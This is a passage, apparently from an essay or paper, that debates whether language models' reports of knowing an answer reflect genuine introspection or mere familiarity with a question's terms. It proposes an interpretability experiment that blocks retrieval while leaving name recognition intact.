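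The obvious reply is that people may do this too. The psychological experiments described earlier found that the first feeling of knowing an answer depends on how familiar the question's terms are. A person who says "I know this one" before recalling anything is also judging by familiarity. If we call that introspection, it seems inconsistent to deny the word to a model that does the same. Singh and colleagues mention similar evidence, but as a warning that people's apparent introspection about memory can rest on shallow cues such as familiarity.

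The reply works for the first feeling, but on Koriat and Levy-Sadot's account people can revise that feeling as they search their memory. Someone who recognises the name Maple Creek but can't recall its diameter may decide they don't know it after all. A model that did this internally would be checking its own memory for the answer.

Lindsey's argument doesn't rule out that a separate circuit gives a model privileged access. The circuit's activity depends on what that particular model has learned, which an observer who sees only the question doesn't know. A report based on the circuit could therefore pass Song and colleagues' test but fail Lindsey's. Lindsey similarly accepts that the models in Binder and colleagues' experiments predict themselves better because they have privileged access to their own learned concepts, but he calls this self-modelling and reserves "introspection" for access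 to internal states.

The circuits may not be entirely separate, since Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-name feature also weakened fact retrieval in Gemma 2 2B. But there, recognition affects retrieval. For a model to monitor its own recall, its report would have to depend on whether retrieval succeeded.

Researchers could test this by blocking retrieval of a crater's diameter while leaving recognition of its name intact. If the model still said it knew the diameter, its report would have come from recognising the name. If it said, before trying to answer, that it no longer knew, its report would depend on whether it could retrieve the diameter. Claude's mistake about Karpathy suggests that the model would still claim to know, but that is one example from a model that Anthropic released in 2024.
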